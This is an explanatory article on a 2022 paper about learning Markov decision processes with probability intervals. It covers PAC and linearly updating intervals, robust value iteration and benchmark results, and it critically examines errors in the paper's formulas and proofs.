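# Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Suilen, Simão, Parker and Jansen, 2022)

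## The learning problem and the models used to state it

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) is a paper by Marnix Suilen, Thiago D. Simão, David Parker and Nils Jansen, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. It describes a method for learning Markov decision processes (MDPs) from data. MDPs are the standard mathematical models of tasks in which someone acts repeatedly and chance helps determine what happens next. The method keeps a range for every unknown probability and revises the ranges as observations come in. A user can stop the learning at any time and compute the policy, or rule for acting, that does best if the probabilities are as bad as the ranges allow.

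Suilen (the first author), Simão and Jansen worked at Radboud University in Nijmegen, and Parker worked at Oxford. Simão was then a postdoctoral researcher under Jansen. He became an assistant professor at Eindhoven University of Technology in October 2023 and still held that post in March 2026, according to the notice for his talk *Reliable Offline Reinforcement Learning*. He says his research aims to make AI techniques more reliable so that people can use them in real applications.

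The problem comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving whether a system meets a stated requirement. Given an MDP, verification tools can compute the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal and a policy that achieves it. But they need exact probabilities as input, and in most applications people have to estimate these from a limited number of observations. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, still calls exact knowledge "a prohibitive assumption in practice".

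Small errors matter because they accumulate along a path. Suppose a robot must pass through twenty corridors in a row, and its estimated probability of success in each is 0.99. Its estimated chance of getting through all of them is about 0.82, but if the true probability per corridor is 0.95, the true chance is only about 0.36. Optimising over policies can make this worse, since it tends to favour actions whose estimates are too optimistic. A policy that is optimal for a slightly wrong model can therefore do badly in the real environment, with no warning during the computation.

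### States, actions and goals

An MDP has a finite set of states, including one starting state, and a finite set of actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), and for each state and action these probabilities sum to 1 over all next states. They depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state. An MDP can also attach a reward or a cost to each action in each state.

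Suilen's doctoral thesis, *Robust and Reliable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2025), illustrates this with a car that has to find its way to a castle over a grid of roads. Each cell of the grid is a state, and the four compass directions are the actions. On a rainy day the car slips with a probability of, say, 10% and moves two cells instead of one, so it may miss its turn.

A policy assigns each state an action or a random choice among actions. Once the policy is fixed, only chance affects what happens to the car, so the probability of each outcome and the expected reward have definite values. The specification is the formal goal against which a policy is judged. Suilen and colleagues consider reachability goals, which maximise or minimise the probability of ever entering a set of target states, and expected-reward goals, which maximise or minimise the expected total reward collected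 on the way to the target. Reachability extends easily to "reach the target without hitting a trap". A specification may also include a threshold, such as a probability below 1% of entering a critical state.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Even when an MDP's probabilities are known exactly, its outcomes are uncertain, because a car driving in the rain may or may not slip on its next move. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and no amount of data removes it. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the model, such as not knowing whether the slip probability is 10% or 20%, and it can be reduced by driving more in the rain.

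A single estimated probability does not show how uncertain the estimate is. "Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes" gives the example of a coin that lands heads once in two flips and another that lands heads 500 times in a thousand. The observed frequency is one half for both, but the thousand flips justify far more confidence. A range around the estimate can record this difference by being wide after two flips and narrow after a thousand.

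An interval MDP has the same states, actions and rewards as an ordinary MDP, but an interval replaces each unknown probability. It represents the infinite set of ordinary MDPs whose probabilities lie inside the intervals and sum to 1 for each state and action. The 2022 paper's term for an interval MDP is "uncertain MDP". Interval MDPs are a special case of robust MDPs, which also allow sets of possible probabilities with other shapes.

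In an interval MDP, a policy has a worst-case value and a best-case value, because its value depends on which probabilities inside the intervals are the real ones. A robust policy optimises the worst-case value, and an optimistic policy optimises the best-case value. In the notation of Suilen and colleagues, a robust policy for reaching a target solves a MaxMin problem, with the decision-maker maximising and the uncertainty minimising, while an optimistic policy solves a MaxMax problem. When the goal is to minimise, such as keeping the probability of a crash low, the corresponding problems are MinMax and MinMin. The method returns robust policies to the user and follows optimistic ones when it gathers data.

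The robust policy is appealing because it is guaranteed to do at least as well as its worst-case value in any environment that lies inside the interval MDP. If even one true probability falls outside its interval, the policy may do worse than that value.

### How to compute a robust policy

Value iteration is the usual way to solve an ordinary MDP. For a reachability goal, it starts by giving every target state the value 1 and every other state the value 0. It then repeatedly updates the non-target states. For each action in a state, it computes the average value of the next states, weighted by their probabilities, and gives the state the value of its best action. The values rise towards the true probabilities of reaching the target, and the best actions in each state form the policy.

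Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain the robust version, which inserts one more step. Before averaging, it picks the worst probabilities that the intervals permit:

V_new(s) = max over actions a of [ min over permitted P of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ]

For a goal with rewards, the reward for taking a in s goes inside the outer bracket. The inner minimum looks like an optimisation problem in its own right, but for intervals there is a short recipe:

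1. Sort the possible next states by their current value, lowest first.
2. Give every next state the lower end of its interval. Whatever is missing from a total of 1 is the budget.
3. Raise the lowest-valued state towards the upper end of its interval, then the next lowest, and so on until the budget runs out.

The result is a valid probability distribution that puts as much weight as possible on the bad outcomes. Sorting the states in the opposite order gives the optimistic version. When the goal is to minimise, the next states with the highest values are the worst, so the procedure starts from them.

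The recipe works because the worst case for one state and action has no bearing on the worst case for any other, a property called rectangularity. This keeps the computation manageable and means that the robust policy needs neither memory nor randomness. Suilen, Badings and colleagues note that once probabilities at different states may depend on each other, even evaluating a given policy becomes NP-hard in general. However, treating them as independent adds some pessimism. On the rainy grid the slip probability is presumably the same everywhere, but an interval MDP allows a different one in every cell, so the worst case can combine a high slip probability where slipping hurts with a low one where it helps. The resulting value is still a safe bound, but it is lower than necessary.

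### A worked example

Suilen and colleagues illustrate learning on a small MDP. From the starting state s0, action a1 leads to s1 or s2, and action a2 leads to s2 or s3. Once the process reaches s1, s2 or s3, it stays there. The table gives the true probabilities and the intervals at three stages of learning, where ε is a small positive number. The two worst-case columns show the result of applying the recipe above to the goal of avoiding s2.

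| Stage | a1 to s1 | a1 to s2 | Worst case for s2 under a1 | a2 to s2 | a2 to s3 | Worst case for s2 under a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True MDP | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Before any data | [ε, 1−ε] | [ε, 1−ε] | 1−ε | [ε, 1−ε] | [ε, 1−ε] | 1−ε |
| Intermediate | [0.6, 0.8] | [0.25, 0.33] | 0.33 | [0.2, 0.4] | [0.8, 1.0] | 0.2 |
| Later | [0.69, 0.71] | [0.29, 0.31] | 0.31 | [0.05, 0.17] | [0.87, 0.96] | 0.13 |

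At the intermediate stage, the lower bounds for a1 are 0.6 for s1 and 0.25 for s2, which leaves 0.15 to assign. The worst case assigns as much of this as possible to the bad state s2, which reaches its upper bound of 0.33 after receiving 0.08. The remaining 0.07 goes to s1, which ends at 0.67. For a2, the lower bounds are 0.2 for s2 and 0.8 for s3. These already sum to 1, so s2 stays at 0.2 and cannot reach its upper bound of 0.4. The robust policy therefore chooses a2, whose worst-case probability of ending in s2 is 0.2, compared with 0.33 for a1. This is also the right choice in the true MDP, where a2 ends in s2 with probability 0.1.

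The outcome is fortunate, because the interval [0.2, 0.4] does not contain the true probability of moving from s0 to s2 under a2, which is 0.1. If the goal were instead to reach s2, and a2 were the only action, the worst-case value would again be 0.2, since the two intervals for a2 admit only one distribution. Someone relying on that value would expect to reach s2 with probability at least 0.2, which is twice the true probability. If a1 were also available, the error would do no harm, because the robust policy would choose a1, whose worst-case probability of reaching s2 is 0.25 and whose true probability is 0.3. Whether a wrong interval leads to a false assurance depends on the goal and the other available actions, and a user who does not know the true MDP cannot tell from the intervals alone.

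By the later stage, each of the four intervals contains its true value. If s2 is the target and a2 is the only action, the worst-case value is now 0.05, a valid lower bound on the true value of 0.1.

### The assumption that the graph is known

In the row "before any data", the learner has no data on the four probabilities, but it already has the list of transitions. The method's main assumption is that the user knows the graph of the true MDP, meaning which transitions exist and which of them are certain. Impossible transitions keep probability 0 throughout, certain ones keep probability 1, and every other transition starts with the interval [ε, 1−ε] unless the user has a better one.

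The user may choose ε freely and does not need to know the smallest probability in the true MDP, but a very rare transition can then start with an interval that excludes its true probability. For example, if ε is 0.01 and an accident happens once in ten thousand attempts, the initial interval excludes the accident's probability, and learning has to adjust the interval to include it.

Every interval must have a lower end above zero. Suppose an action reaches the target with probability p and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. Repeated attempts eventually succeed with probability 1 if p is positive, however small, but never succeed if p is zero. Including zero in the interval therefore makes the worst-case value drop from 1 to 0. It also leaves no single graph for the standard algorithms for goals with target states, which analyse the graph in advance. Suilen writes that he and his coauthors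 made the assumption mainly to keep robust value iteration efficient. He suggests a weaker assumption as a possible replacement, in which the user knows only some lower bound on the transition probabilities that occur, but this would require different equations for computing the values.

Because of this assumption, the method cannot discover a state that nobody listed or a connection that the user believed impossible. If the car can skid into a ditch and the model has no state for the ditch, more data will not add one. Other methods do build up the set of states from observations, but Suilen and colleagues point out that those that learn MDPs give single estimates of the probabilities instead of ranges. The 2022 paper addresses the narrower case in which an engineer knows the states and the possible transitions between them but not the probabilities.

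### The learning loop

With these pieces in place the problem is to learn the probabilities of the true MDP, with the specification guiding the effort, in such a way that a robust policy is available at every point along the way. The procedure has four steps:

1. Input. The user supplies a starting interval MDP and a specification, together with a way to run the true MDP and record what happens. A steady stream of observations from it will also do.
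2. Robust policy. Robust value iteration computes the robust policy for the current intervals and its worst-case value.
3. Learning. If that value is not good enough, the learner runs one or more trajectories through the true MDP, following an optimistic policy that steers it towards promising or poorly known parts. It counts the transitions it observes, turns the counts into new intervals, and returns to step 2.
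4. Output. When the process stops, the user receives the latest interval MDP, the robust policy and its worst-case value.

The learning loop can stop automatically when the specification has a threshold and the worst-case value meets it. If the goal is only to maximise or minimise a value, a person has to decide when to stop, because no test can establish that the best possible value has been reached.

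Suilen and colleagues initially assume a single true MDP with fixed probabilities. They use an interval MDP as a temporary model and want its intervals to shrink towards those probabilities. In some other work on robust reinforcement learning, the environment itself may be uncertain or hostile, and the goal is then to learn an interval model. The learning is "anytime" because a user can stop it at any point, even before the first trajectory, and still get a policy. In the small example, this initial policy may take either action and has a worst-case probability of 1−ε of ending in s2.

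## Turning observed counts into probability intervals

In each round of the learning loop, the learner counts how many times it took an action in a state (N) and how many times this led to each possible next state (k). Each of the N outcomes is a new draw from the same unknown distribution. Suilen and colleagues offer two rules for turning these counts into intervals. PAC ("probably approximately correct") intervals contain the true values with a stated probability. Linearly updating intervals (LUIs) are much narrower and respond to surprising data, but they have no such guarantee.

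### PAC intervals

A PAC interval is a single estimate with a margin on either side. For the estimate, Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Supplementary Material)*, combine the counts with a prior that gives each successor i a parameter α_i. They then take the most probable value, known as the maximum a-posteriori estimate. With m successors it is:

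estimate for successor i = (α_i + k_i − 1) / (Σ_j (α_j + k_j) − m)

In the experiments, every α_i is 10, which has the same effect as adding nine observations of each successor. If an action has two possible successors and one occurs in 14 of 20 attempts, its estimated probability is 23/38, or about 0.61, rather than the observed frequency of 0.70.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of N independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. For one transition and an accepted error rate γ, the margin (half the interval's width) is sqrt(log(2/γ) / (2N)), so four times as much data halves it.

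A robust policy relies on all the intervals at once, so the error rate has to cover all of them. If there are T uncertain transitions, each gets the share γ_P = γ/T, and the half-width becomes:

half-width = sqrt(log(2/γ_P) / 2N)

The probability that at least one interval fails to contain the true transition probability is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, which is γ. So the true MDP lies inside the interval MDP with probability at least 1 − γ, and when it does, the worst-case value is a valid bound on the robust policy's performance.

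In the NeurIPS version, Suilen and colleagues mistakenly computed the half-width from the undivided γ and then divided the half-width by the number of transitions. This makes the intervals narrower as the model grows, when they should widen. When Suilen later restated the method, he divided the error rate instead, as in the formula above.

One of the paper's benchmarks, a slippery ten-by-ten grid, has 1,450 transitions. With N = 1,000 and γ = 0.01, the published formula gives a half-width of about 0.000035, and the corrected one gives about 0.079. For a transition with probability 0.55, the observed frequency after 1,000 attempts typically differs from the true probability by about 0.016, which is hundreds of times the published half-width. Correctly adjusting for all 1,450 transitions increases the half-width relatively little, from 0.051 for a single transition to 0.079, because the number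 of transitions appears only inside a logarithm.

Two details weaken the guarantee even in its corrected form. First, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency, but the imaginary observations pull the centre of the interval towards equal probabilities. This hardly matters on the grid. With four successors and N = 1,000, an observed frequency of 0.55 becomes an estimate of 0.54, and this shift of 0.01 is small compared with the interval's half-width of 0.079. With many successors and few observations, the shift can exceed the half-width. Second, Suilen and colleagues never let the lower end of a PAC interval fall below ε, which they set to 0.0001. If a transition's true probability is below ε, the interval therefore excludes it however much data arrive.

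### Stopping after a look at the data

Hoeffding's inequality holds for a number of observations fixed in advance. In the anytime loop, the user checks the worst-case value after every round and stops when it is good enough. This is more likely to happen when the observations are favourable by chance, so stopping this way makes it more likely that the final intervals are wrong and the worst-case value is too optimistic.

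If γ is 0.01 and the user looks ten times, the inequality guarantees only that the chance of at least one wrong interval MDP among the ten is at most 10%. With unlimited looks, the guarantee disappears. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a margin that shrinks as 1/sqrt(N) will, with probability 1, exclude the true value at some point, although this may take an extremely large N. Hoeffding's inequality usually gives wider intervals than necessary, which provides some protection in practice, but 1 − γ is no longer a proven confidence level for the model the user ends up with.

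Suilen calls his restated version "anytime PAC learning", meaning that the guarantee does not include a limit on how much data learning will need. The guarantee still applies to a given N and a fixed confidence level, and he does not discuss a stopping time that depends on the data. Observations along a trajectory are not independent, since earlier outcomes determine which states the learner visits, but he cites a 2008 result by Strehl and Littman that allows the bound to be applied as if they were. The learner must also be able to sample every state and action repeatedly, which in a task with restarts means that every state is reachable from the start.

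To keep the guarantee valid whenever the user stops, one can divide each transition's share γ_P further over all possible sample sizes, giving γ_P/(N(N+1)) to sample size N. These shares add up to γ_P, so all the intervals for all values of N hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − γ. The intervals become moderately wider, with the half-width at N = 1,000 in the grid example rising from 0.079 to about 0.115.

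### Linearly updating intervals

The second rule responds to a weakness of ordinary Bayesian estimates, which can hide a disagreement between the prior guess and the data. Walter (2010), in *"Strong happiness" and other properties of certain imprecise probability models*, gives an example with two cases. In the first, a statistician guesses a probability of 0.75, gives this guess the weight of 8 observations, and then sees 12 hits in 16 attempts. In the second, the guess is 0.25 with the same weight, and all 16 attempts are hits. Both cases end with an estimate of 0.75 and the same variance, even though the data contradicted the guess in the second case, which is called prior-data conflict. Walter (2013), in *Generalized Bayesian Inference under Prior-Data Conflict*, argues that averaging away the conflict creates false certainty and that the intervals should become wider instead.

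Gero Walter and Thomas Augustin proposed a remedy in *Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference* (2009), and Suilen and colleagues adapted it to MDPs. Each transition has an interval [L, U] and a prior strength, which is the number of imaginary past samples behind the interval. The strength is itself a range, [n_min, n_max]. When N new observations arrive, k of them hits, each end moves towards the observed frequency:

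new L = (n·L + k) / (n + N)

new U = (n·U + k) / (n + N)

The choice of n depends on whether the new data fit the current intervals:

- For the lower end, n is n_max if every successor's observed frequency is at or above its own lower end. Otherwise there is a conflict, and n is n_min.
- For the upper end, n is n_max if every successor's observed frequency is at or below its own upper end, and n_min otherwise.

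After the update, n_min and n_max both increase by N. A smaller n gives the old interval less weight, so new data count for more when they conflict with it.

For example, an action with two successors starts by default with both intervals at [0.0001, 0.9999] and a strength of [5, 10]. The first batch of 20 samples contains 14 hits for the first successor and 6 for the second. Both frequencies lie inside the intervals, so n is 10, and the first successor's interval becomes [0.467, 0.800]. Its lower end is in effect the frequency with the ten imaginary samples counted as misses, and its upper end is the frequency with them counted as hits. The second successor's interval becomes [0.200, 0.533], and the strength rises to [25, 30].

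The next batch has only 4 hits in 20. The first successor's frequency of 0.2 is below its lower bound of 0.467, and the second's frequency of 0.8 is above its upper bound of 0.533. Both ends are in conflict, so the update uses n = 25 for both, and the first interval becomes [0.348, 0.533]. The first successor's frequency over the two batches is 18/40, or 0.45, which lies inside this interval.

### The closure theorems

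The worst-case computation works only if the intervals remain usable after every update, which Suilen and colleagues guarantee with two theorems. If an interval satisfies 0 < L ≤ U ≤ 1, the updated interval does too. The lower bound can approach zero but cannot reach it in finitely many steps, so an uncertain transition is never removed from the graph. The lower bound of an LUI can also fall below the initial ε, while that of a PAC interval cannot.

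The second theorem concerns all the successors of an action together. If the old intervals admit at least one valid probability distribution, so do the new ones. Such a distribution requires the lower ends to sum to at most 1 and the upper ends to at least 1. Without one, the worst-case calculation would have no solution. By the same theorem, when there is no conflict, the sum of the lower ends does not fall and the sum of the upper ends does not rise.

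The published proof has a flaw in the conflict case, where Suilen and colleagues reverse an inequality and conclude that certain upper ends cannot fall. In the worked example, one of these ends falls from 0.800 to 0.533. The theorem still holds if all successors of an action have the same strength. The new upper ends then sum to (n·ΣU + N)/(n + N), which is at least 1 whenever ΣU is, and the same calculation works for the lower ends.

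If the strengths differ, which the stated conditions allow, the updated intervals may not contain a valid probability distribution. Suppose two successors both have the interval [0.5, 0.5], with strengths of 100 and 1, and ten observations all go to the first. The new upper ends are 0.545 and 0.045, which sum to less than 1, so no distribution fits. The default settings avoid this problem because all successors start with equal strengths and every update adds the same N to each.

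### Whether a conflict widens an interval

The LUI formulas do not always widen an interval when new data suggest that the true probability lies outside it, although Suilen and colleagues present this widening as a main advantage of LUIs. If both ends use the same n, the new width is the old width multiplied by n/(n + N), which is always less than 1. A conflict makes the interval shrink faster, because the update then uses the smaller n. In the worked example, the width after the second batch is 0.185, but it would have been 0.200 with n = 30.

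With two successors and the default prior, both ends always use the same n. The lower end of one interval and the upper end of the other sum to 1 at the start and after every update. Whenever one frequency is below its interval, the other is therefore above its interval by the same amount, so a conflict at the lower ends always comes with one at the upper ends.

Walter and Augustin's model behaves differently because it tests each end of each interval separately. *On Prior-Data Conflict in Predictive Bernoulli Inferences* (Walter, Augustin and Coolen, 2011) gives the formulas for two outcomes. If the observed frequency is below the interval, the lower end uses the small strength and moves far, while the upper end uses the large strength and moves less. The table compares the two tests. Both starting intervals belong to an action with two mirrored successors, and the second row is an example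 from Walter's slides.

| Old interval | Strength | New data | Joint test, as Suilen and colleagues define it | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.68, 0.72] | [20, 30] | 4 hits in 20 | [0.44, 0.46] | [0.44, 0.512] |
| [0.2, 0.3] | [1, 8] | 16 hits in 16 | [0.953, 0.959] | [0.73, 0.96] |

In both rows the interval widens under separate tests and narrows under the joint test. The joint test can also widen an interval, but only with three or more successors or with intervals that are not mirror images. For instance, suppose three successors have the intervals [0.30, 0.32], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.5], with strength [20, 30], and 20 observations split 12, 4 and 4. Only the upper ends are in conflict, and the first interval doubles in width to [0.42, 0.46].

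It is unclear whether Suilen and colleagues intended the joint test. They describe a conflict in prose as a frequency outside "the current interval", which suggests a separate test for each transition. However, their formal definition refers to all successors, and Suilen repeated it unchanged when he later restated the method. The closure theorems would still hold with separate tests, provided that successors share the same strength. Suilen, Simão and Parker released the Java code as *LUIaard*, and anyone reproducing the experiments should check which test it applies.

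With the default strengths of [5, 10], a starting interval of [0.0001, 0.9999] and no limit on how far the strengths may grow, a conflict never widens an interval, even under separate tests. The two strengths always differ by 5, which is too little to offset the normal shrinking. Widening needs a larger gap relative to the strengths themselves, which a user can maintain by capping the strengths when the environment may change.

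The size of the batches also affects the result. Walter and colleagues point out that a single observation, however ordinary, conflicts with almost any interval because its frequency is 0 or 1. They also find it "somewhat picky" to count 7 successes in 10 as a conflict with an expected maximum of 0.6. Order matters for the same reason. Walter starts from [0, 0.5] with strength [1, 10]. If 7 hits in 10 arrive first and 1 in 10 afterwards, the interval ends as [0.23, 0.49], but processing the same 20 observations together gives [0.27, 0.43]. With separate tests, step-by-step updating never gives a narrower interval than a single update. With the joint test, it can. The 40 observations of the worked example gave [0.348, 0.533] in two batches but would have given [0.360, 0.560] in one.

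### Convergence without a guarantee

If the true MDP does not change, every LUI converges to the true probability as the number of samples grows, whatever the batch size. Suilen and colleagues also write that later updates will correct an interval that misses the true probability. The error does go to zero, but this doesn't guarantee that the interval will contain the true probability at any particular moment, or even most of the time.

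The reason is that LUIs shrink too fast. With a strength of 10 and the prior [0, 1], the width after N observations without conflict is 10/(10 + N), so it falls roughly as 1/N. The sampling error of the observed frequency falls only as 1/sqrt(N). The interval therefore narrows around the observed frequency before that frequency gets close to the true probability.

The size of the effect follows from the definition. If the true probability is 0.5 and all the data arrive in one batch, the interval contains 0.5 exactly when the number of hits is within 5 of N/2. The table shows how often this happens, together with the PAC half-width for a single transition with γ = 0.01.

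| N | Typical sampling error | LUI half-width | Chance that the LUI contains 0.5 | PAC half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 73% | 0.163 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 27% | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 9% | 0.016 |

More data therefore make the interval more accurate but less likely to contain the true probability. For the interval to contain it 95% of the time at N = 10,000, the prior would need a strength of almost 200. The required strength grows with sqrt(N), so no fixed strength works for a user who may stop at any time.

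For a whole model with ten independent actions of this kind and 100 observations of each, the chance that every interval contains the true probability falls to about 4%. With PAC intervals, the worst-case value is probably a safe bound because the true MDP probably lies inside the interval MDP, but this reasoning doesn't apply to LUIs. LUIs can still give a safe bound if pessimism at some transitions outweighs wrong intervals at others, though only experiments can show how often that happens.

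## Exploring, stopping and testing in a fixed environment

Suilen and colleagues explore with the optimistic policy rather than the robust one because the intervals become informative only where the learner collects data. Suppose one action reaches the target with a probability in [0.60, 0.65], while another, which the learner has never tried, has the interval [0.0001, 0.9999]. The robust policy takes the first action because its lower bound is higher, while the optimistic policy takes the second because its upper bound is higher. Trying the second action lets the learner find out whether it is good. If it is bad, its upper bound soon drops below 0.65 and the optimistic policy switches to the first. A learner that explored with the robust policy could stay with the first action forever.

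This only works if the upper ends are not too low, which LUIs do not ensure. One of the test problems has 99 actions, the best of which succeeds with probability 0.99. If the learner's first attempt at this action fails, the upper end of its LUI falls to (5 × 0.9999)/6, or 0.83. The learner will then almost certainly not try it again, because the action with success probability 0.98 should keep a higher upper end. This happens in about one run in a hundred and lowers the success probability by only 0.01. But it means LUIs may fail to converge under purely optimistic exploration, since convergence requires sampling every action again and again. Suilen and colleagues add random actions to the exploration only when the environment may change.

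The method does not make exploration safe. The worst-case value applies to the robust policy, but during learning the system follows a policy that assumes the most favourable probabilities, which can lead it into traps or collisions. Suilen and colleagues assume that they can sample the true MDP freely. They contrast this with work by Lim and colleagues (2013) and Derman and colleagues (2019), who explore with a robust policy to keep performance reasonable while collecting data. Exploring with a robust policy can slow the search for an optimal one, but it may be the only acceptable way to learn with a real aircraft.

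### Restarts and updates

A trajectory begins in the starting state and ends when its outcome is certain. For a reachability goal, this happens in any state from which reaching the target is either guaranteed or impossible, such as a trap. The learner can find these states in advance because the graph is known. Ending trajectories there concentrates the data on transitions that matter for the specification. The rest of the model keeps its initial intervals, so an interval MDP learned for one goal may be of little use for another.

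The learner recomputes its policies only when its visit count for some state-action pair has doubled since the last update, rather than after every trajectory. A count can double only about 20 times in a million visits, which keeps the number of robust computations manageable.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix differs slightly from this description. Its test also succeeds for a state-action pair with no visits, because zero new visits equal zero old ones. On the grid, the learner restarts as soon as it falls into a trap, so it never acts there. Implemented as written, the pseudocode would therefore trigger an update after every trajectory. This affects LUIs in particular, because their result depends on how the data are divided into batches.

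### When to stop

If the specification has no threshold, a person has to decide when to stop the loop. PAC intervals let this person bound how much a better policy could still gain. In his thesis, Suilen states that the true optimal value lies between the robust and optimistic values with the chosen confidence. If the robust policy guarantees a success probability of 0.30 and the optimistic value is 0.32, then, at that confidence, no other policy can beat the guarantee by more than 0.02. If the specification does have a threshold and even the optimistic value misses it, no policy is likely to meet it. Both tests need to be adjusted for repeated looks at the data, and neither has a guarantee with LUIs.

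### The six benchmarks

Suilen and colleagues tested the method on six small problems whose true probabilities they knew.

| Benchmark | Task | True probabilities | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Advance through 30 states; a failure leads back to the start | Success 0.95, 0.05 or 0.5, depending on the action | Minimise the expected number of steps |
| Aircraft | Steer one of two approaching aircraft up, down or level | Own manoeuvres succeed with 0.8; the other aircraft's with 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 | Maximise the chance of passing without a collision |
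| Grid | Cross a ten-by-ten grid from the north-west to the north-east corner | 0.55 for the intended direction, 0.15 for each other one | Maximise the chance of arriving without hitting a trap |
| Bandit | Choose one of 99 actions | Success 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99 | Maximise the chance of success |
| Favourable betting game | Start with 10 coins and make six bets of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 | Win 0.8 | Maximise the expected number of coins |
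| Unfavourable betting game | As above | Win 0.2 | As above |

Each betting game has 300 states and 1,502 transitions. The chain is smaller but very sensitive to errors, because reaching its end takes 29 successes in a row. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of steps is:

expected steps = (p^−29 − 1) / (1 − p)

This is about 68.5 for p = 0.95 and 202 for p = 0.90. For p = 0.5 it is about 1.07 billion.

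Mistakes also do more harm closer to the target. If the policy uses the 0.5 action only in the first state, the expected number of steps rises from 68.5 to about 72. The same mistake in the last state before the target raises it to 130, because a failure there loses all the earlier progress. Using the 0.5 action in each of the last ten states raises it to about 36,000. The learner also has the least data on these late states, because it must pass through the earlier ones to reach them.

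### Settings and measures

The comparison covers four ways of learning the probabilities. The first two are LUIs, which start from the default prior with strength [5, 10], and PAC intervals with an error rate of γ = 0.01. The third uses only the maximum a-posteriori (MAP) estimates at the centres of the PAC intervals. These have no ranges, so the optimistic and robust policies coincide, and the learner explores by following the policy that currently looks best. The fourth is a modified version of UCRL2, a reinforcement learning algorithm by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010). Suilen and colleagues ran each experiment 100 times, for up to a million trajectories.

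After each update they computed two main measures:

- Performance is the value of the current robust policy on the true MDP.
- Estimation error is the worst-case value minus this performance. Suilen and colleagues want it close to zero but "do not accept" methods with positive errors, because the policy then does worse than promised.

They also report a model error, which is the average distance between each true probability and the farther end of its interval. On this measure, a narrow interval that lies 0.01 away from the true probability scores better than a wide one that contains it. None of the three measures shows how often the intervals contain the true probabilities.

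### Results

LUI found an optimal policy first in every environment, although PAC did about equally well on the chain and the grid. On the chain, both switched to wrong actions after about five trajectories, probably because they had poor estimates for the later states, and recovered after about 100. UCRL2 made the same kind of mistake after about 1,000 trajectories and found the optimal policy only after 100,000.

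In the unfavourable betting game, the best policy is never to bet. The interval methods chose it from the start, because a bet gains coins on average only if the probability of winning exceeds 0.5, and in the worst case it does not. This makes the game an easy test for them. MAP estimation needed almost 10,000 trajectories to find this policy. Its estimates start at 0.5, where a bet looks fair, and a single early win raises the estimate to 10/19, or 0.53. Staking all 10 coins at the start then seems to be worth 10.5 coins on average, when it is really worth 4. The learner can make this mistake in hundreds of combinations of state and bet.

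Suilen and colleagues conclude that the interval methods are conservative in general, with some exceptions in the full results, while MAP estimates often overstate a policy's performance. They also found that LUI had the best estimation errors of the four methods. In the appendix, the scales of the error plots end at zero for the aircraft and the grid but extend to 0.1 for the bandit and to 7 coins for the unfavourable betting game. The errors above zero in the betting game must come from the MAP estimates, since a player who never bets is certain to keep the initial 10 coins.

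These plots show averages over 100 runs. The average error can be below zero even when some runs have a positive error, so the results do not show how likely a single promise is to be false.

LUIs can give conservative worst-case values even when many of their intervals miss the true probability, as the chain shows. Suppose the learner has completed 1,000 trajectories with the best action, all the data arrived in one batch, and the prior strength was 10. More than half of the intervals then miss their true probability. But the lower end of each interval still counts ten imaginary failures, and the effect of these adds up over 29 states, while the sampling errors partly cancel out. The worst-case value is about 76 steps instead of the true 68.5, with a typical sampling error of only 1.5 steps, so the bound almost certainly holds. The margin shrinks faster than the sampling error and falls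 below it after about 25,000 trajectories. From then on, it is quite possible for the bound to be wrong, but typically by less than one step. Errors have less opportunity to cancel in a model where the value depends on one or two transitions.

Suilen and colleagues also varied the prior strength on the grid, from [5, 15] to [40, 50], and found little difference in performance. They do not report the effect on the estimation error, where a stronger prior should matter more because it keeps the intervals wider.

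### The UCRL2 baseline

The comparison with UCRL2 is weak evidence, because the modified version has extremely wide intervals. The original algorithm computes a limit on the total difference between the estimated and true distributions, summed over all next states. Suilen and colleagues use this limit as the half-width of every single interval:

half-width = sqrt(14 · |S| · log(2 · |A| · t / γ) / N)

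Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, t is the number of steps so far, and N is the number of visits to the state-action pair. With the grid's 100 states and four actions, the half-width stays above 1 until N exceeds 1,400 · log(800 · t). At t = 100,000, this is 1,400 × 18.2, or about 25,500 visits. Until then, every unknown probability has the interval [0.0001, 1], regardless of the data. The lower end for a transition with probability 0.55 starts to rise only when the half-width falls below 0.55, which takes more than 80,000 visits. The corrected PAC formula gives a half-width of 0.016 after 25,500 visits.

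These intervals are much wider than necessary. Increases and decreases within a distribution must balance, so a single probability can account for at most half of the total difference. Since the learner knows the graph, it could also replace the 100 states in the formula with the four possible successors of an action. Together, these changes would make the intervals ten times narrower and reduce the 25,500 visits to about 255.

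The width of the intervals is a simpler explanation for UCRL2's slow progress than its broader exploration, which is the reason Suilen and colleagues give. On the chain, the half-width stays above 1 for about 8,000 visits, and a good policy visits the last states only about once per trajectory. In the thesis, Suilen calls the baseline "UCRL" and notes that it is not an exact implementation of UCRL2. The results are therefore little evidence of how LUI compares with a well-adapted version of the algorithm.

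### Which formula produced the PAC results

The NeurIPS paper contains the faulty PAC formula, so the PAC results may be faulty too. Suilen and colleagues do not say whether they are. Their corrected version of the paper changes the formula but not the account of the results. Suilen's thesis has the corrected formula, the same settings and nearly the same account of the results, and it does not mention new runs.

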